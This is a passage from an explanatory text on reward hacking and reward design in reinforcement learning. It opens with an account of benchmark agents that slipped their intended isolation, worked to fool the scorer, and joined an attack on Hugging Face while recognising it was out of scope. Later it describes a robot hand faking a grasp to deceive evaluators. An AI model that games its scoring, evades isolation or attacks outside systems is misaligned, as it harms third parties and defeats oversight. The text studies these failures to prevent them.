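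The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark in which each had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a code as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the specified weakness didn't allow a break-in, which the benchmark's creators hadn't realised. Many agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

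The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct codes without completing their tasks. They didn't rely on this, because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. METR understands that OpenAI never implemented that check. The score was too broad, because it would have accepted a code obtained in the wrong way. But this gap can't explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. If they had known about it, they could have submitted their codes and stopped. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, as part of a larger effort to fool the check they imagined.

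Adding the missing check might not have helped, since the agents already behaved as if it existed. They expected the scorer to check whether they had the right code and had used the specified weakness, neither of which concerns damage to other companies. On METR's account, neither the actual score nor the one the agents imagined included a criterion for severe failure. METR found that agents still recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, but joined it anyway.

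The environment explains more about the timing and scale. An agent with an impossible task, like a model in ImpossibleBench, can't pass honestly. If OpenAI had removed those tasks or let agents report them and stop, fewer agents would presumably have looked for a way to cheat. If the isolation had worked, the agents couldn't have pooled their efforts or reached another company's systems. Still, an impossible task doesn't make an attack inevitable, and only a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched took part.

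A benchmark score changes a model's behaviour only if developers train on it, so the agents' willingness to cheat must have come from something other than the evaluation, most likely earlier training. CyberScoop (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI concluded the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the incident. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's timeline included a training run in May and mentioned a reward signal, and he suspects that training is the key to what went wrong.

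OpenAI's technical report also points towards training. Its lessons include that reward hacking is common in both training and evaluations, and that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. Rewarding a model for solving hard tasks would encourage persistence, and if the reward didn't penalise forbidden methods, the model could persist in using those too. METR's investigation can't confirm this explanation because it didn't cover the earlier incidents in training.

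OpenAI and METR give slightly different accounts of the motive. OpenAI's explanation, as Small (2026) reports in Entrepreneur, is that the models were searching for answers online in order to cheat, which the company calls reward hacking. METR concluded that the agents focused more on the scorer than on the answers. Its more specific account draws on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, but there was so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. On both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the task.

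"Reward hacking" is therefore a fair description of the aim, but it doesn't identify which reward produced the behaviour. If the earlier training fully rewarded success by forbidden methods, its reward lacked a limit on methods, and correcting the July benchmark's score would have come too late. If that training penalised such methods whenever it detected them, the fault lay in detection or in what the models learned from the penalties, and another written prohibition might have changed little.

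## Repairing a specification that is too broad

The obvious repair is to add the missing criterion to the specification, as researchers did in many of the cases from games and simulators. When a failure would be severe, the designer needs to find the missing criterion before the failure happens, and several research groups have built tools to help.

### Searching for gaps during design

A reward for a self-driving car may work on every road its designer has tried and fail on the next one. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that chooses the next road to try. It treats the designer's current reward as evidence about the true one. A candidate for the true reward is plausible if it gives a high score to the driving that the current reward produces on the roads tried so far. The program then picks the road that should narrow down the candidates most once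 the designer has revised the reward for it. For example, if two candidates differ only in how heavily they penalise driving close to traffic cones, a road with a cone beside the fastest route can distinguish them.

He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane, with a reward made of six weighted terms, such as speed and closeness to other cars. With simulated designers, the program's roads led to better rewards than random roads or the most crowded roads. One road that exposed a crash had only two other cars on it. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then designed rewards over four rounds. The program's roads led to the fewest violations of seven tests, which included avoiding collisions and staying on the track. Some of the roads that the experts rated most revealing produced near misses, which violated none of the seven tests.

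The program can only choose among situations already in the simulator. If no simulated road has a pedestrian on it, no choice of road will reveal that the reward ignores pedestrians. He and Dragan acknowledge that the method works best when the simulated situations include everything the car will meet after release, and that otherwise it may still fail in ways nobody anticipated.

Designers can also check a reward against people's preferences before training anything. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced, compares how a person and a reward function rank the same set of outcomes. If P pairs come out in the same order and Q in opposite orders, and there are no ties, the coefficient is

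(P − Q) / (P + Q).

Kendall's rank correlation coefficient is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they disagree completely. The paper's example gives a car 10 points for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A drive with a 10 percent chance of crashing is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, more than staying parked, while a person would probably rather stay parked. The points and the person rank the four options (arriving, staying parked, crashing and the risky drive) the same way in five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

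That reward permits one crash in ten trips. Another reward, whose only error is ranking parking above a safe arrival, would also score 0.67, even though the worst result would be a car that stays at home. The coefficient counts disagreements without weighting them by the harm each could do.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient helps people choose and adjust rewards. In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for the Hungry Thirsty grid. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 percent of the time without the coefficient and 93 percent with it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder task, in which 11 practitioners set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts when the designer had seen the coefficient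 and in 20 percent when the designer hadn't. With six people in one group and five in the other, both averages are very uncertain. The researchers also assumed that the eight terms were sufficient to express the goal, so participants could correct a wrong weight but had no way to find out that a term was missing.

Language models can now do much of the revising. In the methods that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares, a model writes several reward functions as code, software trains an agent on each, and the results guide the next revision. In one run, where a robot arm had to press a button, success rates for the first eight reward functions ranged from 0 to 89 percent.

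Two of the researchers then watched videos of agents trained on these rewards. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 agents earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, and the two researchers judged all nine unnatural. To check whether reinforcement learning had just found odd movements, the researchers also scripted some by hand. Hopping while facing backwards and rocking on the spot earned comparable scores. In a patient-care simulation, a robot scored well at scratching an itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300-kilogram object.

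The study is small, and both raters helped write the paper. But the scripted movements show, without relying on anyone's taste, that the benchmark's reward was too broad, because rocking on the spot isn't walking. Most of the methods keep whichever reward raises the benchmark score, so they can improve the terms and weights indefinitely without adding a criterion that the benchmark lacks.

### Constraints instead of penalties

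A penalty lets enough success offset a failure. A constraint sets a limit on failures, and the agent seeks the highest reward within it. The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, with its states, actions, probabilities and rewards, is called a Markov decision process. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a cap:

maximise the expected reward, subject to: expected cost i ≤ dᵢ for every i.

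The delivery robot from the earlier example makes 10 deliveries an hour with no collisions when it drives carefully, and 15 with an average of 0.3 collisions when it drives fast. If the owner allows an average of at most 0.01 collisions an hour, the robot can drive fast for a fraction q of the time, where 0.3q ≤ 0.01, so q is at most 1/30. The best policy uses the whole allowance and makes 10 + 5/30 ≈ 10.17 deliveries an hour.

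No fixed penalty for collisions singles out this policy, as the hourly values show:

| Points lost per collision | Always fast | Fast 1/30 of the time | Always careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 10.07 | 10 |
| 16.7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 9 | 9.97 | 10 |

At any penalty other than the break-even value of 16.7, one of the two original policies earns the most points. At 16.7, every mixture of the two earns 10 points, including one that drives fast all day, so the reward gives no reason to stop at 1/30.

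*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows by example that sometimes no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the desired policy. It proposes varying the penalty and including its current value in the state, so that the agent can respond to it. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the cap and falls while the agent stays below it.

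An hour of fast driving puts the delivery robot on average 0.29 collisions over the cap, and a careful hour puts it 0.01 under. If the penalty changes in proportion, one fast hour raises it as much as 29 careful hours lower it. The robot drives carefully until the penalty falls below 16.7, drives fast for an hour, then drives carefully for another 29. Over those 30 hours it makes 29 × 10 + 15 = 305 deliveries, or 10.17 an hour.

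*Saute RL* (2022) gives the same scheme for any number of constraints, each with its own adjustable penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) applies multipliers to robots and removes the ordinary reward. The designer states everything as a constraint, and training sets their weights, which replaces some manual tuning.

Some other goals can't be expressed by any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a robot passes two junctions on each trip and must keep left at both or right at both. A Markov reward gives L₁ or R₁ at the first junction and L₂ or R₂ at the second. The acceptable routes earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, and the unacceptable ones earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Each pair of routes adds up to the same total, so the acceptable routes can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

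*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by Abel and colleagues, considers three ways of describing a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. It proves that, for each, some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, and it provides efficient methods for finding a suitable reward when one exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), by Skalse and Abate, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to produce a given ranking of policies.

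These limits depend on what the state contains. If the state at the second junction records which side the robot took at the first, a reward can penalise a switch. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that later work resolved a counterexample from Abel and colleagues this way, by constructing a different state. Adding a clock to the delivery robot's state would allow a reward for one fast hour in thirty, but the designer would first have to work out that one in thirty was the right number.

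A cap removes the need to weigh collisions against deliveries, but the robot still has a reason to use up whatever the cap allows. In the example, it drives dangerously on purpose for one hour in thirty. If the owner wants no avoidable collisions, the cap has to be zero. If even careful driving caused 0.02 collisions an hour, the robot could meet a cap of 0.01 only by staying parked at least half the time. A cap on the average number of collisions also counts a scraped kerb and an injured pedestrian equally, so injuries need a separate cap.

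Constraints, like penalties, require someone to name and measure each cost. Singha (2026) points out in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a reward that fails to capture the true objective.

### Penalising change in general

Some researchers have tried to avoid listing every harm by penalising side effects of any kind. Victoria Krakovna and other DeepMind researchers proposed a measure called relative reachability in 2018. It estimates how easily the agent could reach each possible state from where it is now, and compares this with a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. If R(x; s) is a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can reach state s from state x, the penalty is the average over all states s of

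max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(current; s)).

Suppose a room has 100 possible states, and the vase is intact in 50 of them. A robot that breaks the vase can no longer reach those 50. If R is 1 for every state the robot can reach and 0 otherwise, the penalty is the average drop in R, which is 0.5, and the designer doesn't have to mention vases to get it. Moving a box adds no penalty, because the robot could put the box back.

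Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation, which replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals, possibly random ones. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each goal after taking the action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the average size of the difference, whether the agent's abilities go down or up. If taking a master key would raise a robot's best possible score on an auxiliary goal from 5 to 50, the penalty for that goal is 45. Relative reachability penalises only losses, so it wouldn't discourage the robot from taking the key.

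Both methods prevented many unwanted side effects in small grid worlds. Turner and colleagues later tested theirs in SafeLife, a larger game based on Conway's Game of Life, and agents there disturbed less of their surroundings while still completing their tasks.

A penalty for side effects needs a carefully chosen baseline. If the agent is penalized for differences from the starting state, it has a reason to prevent changes that people make, such as eating a meal. If it is penalized for differences from a world in which it never acted, it may undo its own good work. Krakovna and her co-workers describe an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after collecting its reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive.

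Changes the owner wants are a harder problem, because many useful jobs are irreversible. Suppose the designer sets the penalty at λ times the fraction of possible states that a robot puts out of reach. The owner asks the robot to demolish a shed, which earns 10 points but puts 80 percent of states out of reach. On the way, the robot can save time worth 2 points by breaking a vase, which puts 10 percent out of reach. Protecting the vase requires 0.1λ > 2, so λ must exceed 20. Demolishing the shed is worthwhile only if 0.8λ < 10, so λ must be below 12.5. No value of λ meets both conditions.

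The penalty measures how much the robot changes its surroundings, which is a poor guide to how much harm it does. An injury may make few states unreachable in the robot's model of the world, especially if that model represents people only by their positions. To penalize the injury more heavily, the designer would have to choose states or auxiliary goals that reflect it, which again requires thinking of injuries beforehand.

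### Treating the written reward as evidence

An agent can also treat the written reward as a clue about what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a designer writes a reward with particular environments in mind and checks that it leads to good behaviour there. The reward then provides information about what the designer wants in those environments, but little about what they want in others.

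In their model, a trajectory has numerical features, such as the number of squares of grass it crosses, and a reward is a list of weights on the features. The probability that a designer whose true weights are w* writes down the weights w̃ is proportional to

exp(β × w*·φ̃),

where φ̃ is the average feature count of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment, and β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. The product w*·φ̃ is the true value of that behaviour. The robot starts with some prior beliefs about w* and updates them after seeing w̃.

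Lavaland applies this to a grid. The designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training maps are 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, so she writes a reward that covers dirt, grass and the target. The test maps also have lava on 5 percent of their squares. No training trajectory crosses lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero and the true weight on lava has no effect on the probability. Seeing Alice's reward therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was before.

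Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth −1, 0 or +1 points, and each move loses 0.1 points. The direct route takes 4 moves, two of them onto lava, while a detour takes 8 moves over dirt.

| Route | Lava worth −1 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +1 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −2.4 | −0.4 | 1.6 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
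| Detour | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

A robot that maximises the average over possible rewards drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample possible rewards and plan for the worst of them, which favours the detour around the lava.

The experiments compared how often the robot touched lava when it used the new method and when it took Alice's reward literally. In two easy conditions, the robot had sensors designed for the terrain. In the first, these included a lava indicator that Alice had never needed. In the second, two sensors agreed throughout training, but on the test maps one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The new method reduced contact with lava in both conditions. In the second, the robot went to the target on which both sensors agreed.

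Two harder conditions removed these indicators. In both, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and nothing in its software represented lava. In one version, the researchers fitted Alice's reward directly to 1,000 samples of the familiar terrains. The new method still steered the robot around the lava, and the pattern of results was essentially the same as in the easy conditions. In the other version, a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. Every method did much worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. That label removed most of the evidence that the square was unfamiliar before the robot planned its route.

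Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. They expect asking the designer about unfamiliar things to work better, but they didn't test this. Worst-case planning also depends on what is assigned zero reward. If it is the starting position, a very uncertain robot will stay there. The researchers got the best results by comparing each route with typical behaviour in training, and they think this worked because the test maps resembled the training maps.

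The true reward must also be among the candidates the robot considers. If the robot saw each type of terrain only as a mixture of red, green and blue, a weighted sum of the three colours probably couldn't express what Alice wants.

Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in training, so it is best suited to gaps that appear only after training. In CoastRunners, the boat circled in a lagoon that was part of the training game. A system using this method would have treated the circling as evidence of what the designers wanted, unless they had noticed it and changed the score.

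Singha proposes a related method, which reduces the value of rewards that look unreliable. The agent keeps several estimates of how good each action is, and several annotators also score it. If μ is the average estimate, the agent ranks actions by

J = μ / (1 + λ(ασ₁ + βσ₂)),

where σ₁ measures disagreement among the estimates, σ₂ measures disagreement among the annotators, and λ, α and β are weights. Suppose the weighted disagreement, λ(ασ₁ + βσ₂), is 1 for an action worth 8 points and 0 for one worth 5. The first action's score drops to 4, so the agent chooses the second.

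Singha tested this in a grid with a goal worth 10 points and traps that also gave points but weren't what the designer wanted. The main result is that visits to the traps over the last 100 episodes fell 93.6 percent, from about 4,290 with a standard method to 274 with the new one. The mean reward also fell, from 165.87 to 1.23. Singha attributes this to the agent avoiding the traps, but an average so far below the goal's 10 points suggests that the agent seldom reached the goal either. Another table in the paper, also for the last 100 episodes on a grid of the same size, gives 141 visits for the standard method and 10 for the new one. The annotators were simulated, so the experiment doesn't establish that real people would disagree about the right actions.

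The formula also works only for positive values. If an uncertain action has an expected value of −8, dividing by 2 raises its score to −4, which ranks it above an action whose value is known to be −5. Singha's proofs that the score behaves sensibly assume that the value isn't negative, but an action that risks a severe failure may well have a negative value.

Another difficulty is that the method assumes rewards are most wrong where uncertainty is highest, but a forgotten criterion needn't cause any disagreement. If every annotator scores a delivery by its speed and none considers pedestrians, their scores will agree closely, and with enough experience the agent's own estimates will too. The formula would then not reduce the reward for dangerous driving.

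### Learning the reward from people

A system can also learn its reward from people's judgements. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which of two short clips a person would prefer, and used the network's output as the reward. Muslimani and colleagues describe the usual version of this method. If the learned reward gives two clips total scores of G₁ and G₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

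exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)).

If the learned reward gives two clips scores of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward until the predictions fit the choices people made. Nobody has to list the criteria, and a person can reject behaviour that no designer had imagined, as long as it appears in a clip and the person can see what is wrong with it.

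Christiano's team trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using people's judgments of its attempts on video. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping, and the evaluators couldn't tell the difference. The researchers then added thick lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

The people correctly wanted the hand to hold the object, but they could judge this only from the image. If a real grasp and a fake one look identical, people will choose each about half the time, and the learned reward will score them equally. Covering the object from the camera's viewpoint takes much less precision than picking it up, so training is likely to find the fake grasp first. A second camera would have prevented this particular trick.

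Better cameras don't reveal every failure. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people's ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 in the simulated care tasks. Contact force is hard to see on video, so a viewer may not notice that a robot is crushing somebody's arm. The researchers also used a vision-language model, which accepts images and text, as a judge. It scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and people discovered this when they inspected the videos.

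Rare failures may never reach the evaluator. Muslimani and colleagues learned a reward for the simulated spacecraft from 148 pairs of clips. If a severe failure occurred in one clip in a thousand, 296 different clips would have about a 26 percent chance of including one. The researchers chose clips that show very different kinds of behaviour, which improves the odds only if the failure is among the kinds they collect.

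A preference for one clip over another also doesn't show how much better the preferred clip is. An evaluator who prefers a smooth landing gives the same answer whether the alternative is a bumpy landing or a fatal crash. Training can recover some of the difference from comparisons with other clips, but only if there are enough of them.

Muslimani and colleagues adapted the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient into Soft-TAC, a training objective that largely ignores pairs the learned reward gets badly wrong. Suppose the reward scores the rejected clip 5 points higher than the preferred one. Under the usual objective, the gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.99, where the maximum is 1. Under Soft-TAC with a sensitivity of 1, it is about 0.0002. This prevents mislabelled pairs from distorting the reward, and in a racing game it produced faster driving than the usual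 objective did. But the reward may also get a pair wrong because it has no term for something the person noticed. For example, if the reward has no term for injury and only one pair shows an injury, Soft-TAC may treat that pair as noise.

The racing experiments also illustrate how a learned reward reflects the preferences in its examples. The learned penalty for collisions fell almost to zero when the examples favoured aggressive driving and rose to 2.4 when they favoured timid driving, compared with 0.5 in the game's default reward. Both results were intended, but somebody who preferred exciting clips without thinking about collisions might get a near-zero penalty by accident.

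### The cost of too many criteria

Each extra criterion can make a reward rarer and so harder to learn from, like the reward for winning NetHack. Suppose an untrained agent meets each criterion half the time, independently of the others, and earns a reward only when it meets all of them. With three criteria it succeeds on average once in 8 attempts, and with ten about once in 1,000. If training compares attempts in groups of eight, fewer than 1 percent of the groups will contain a success when there are ten criteria, and the rest give the agent nothing to learn from.

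Giving partial credit for each criterion makes learning easier, but it also lets a model make up for failing an important criterion by meeting easy ones, as happened with medical rubrics. Designers can sometimes keep the strict reward and change the training instead, as Popov and colleagues did by changing where practice episodes started.

Extra criteria can also exclude good solutions. If each criterion wrongly rejects 5 percent of the remaining acceptable solutions, 20 criteria leave only 36 percent of the original acceptable solutions. The coding tests that required a particular function name had this fault, and a rule requiring conventional moves in Go would have excluded AlphaGo's Move 37.

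He and Dragan had a similar reason for not turning their seven driving tests into hard constraints. Sharp braking is uncomfortable and normally undesirable, but it is the right response to an accident ahead. A designer could add an exception for accidents, but would then have to decide what counts as an accident and check that the car can detect one.

Some criteria are also difficult to apply consistently. Requiring natural movement would have ruled out the humanoid that hopped while facing backwards. But in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters' scores correlated at only 0.54 for naturalness, compared with 0.83 for whether the robot had completed its task. A reward based on one rater's idea of natural movement would therefore rule out some solutions that the other would accept.
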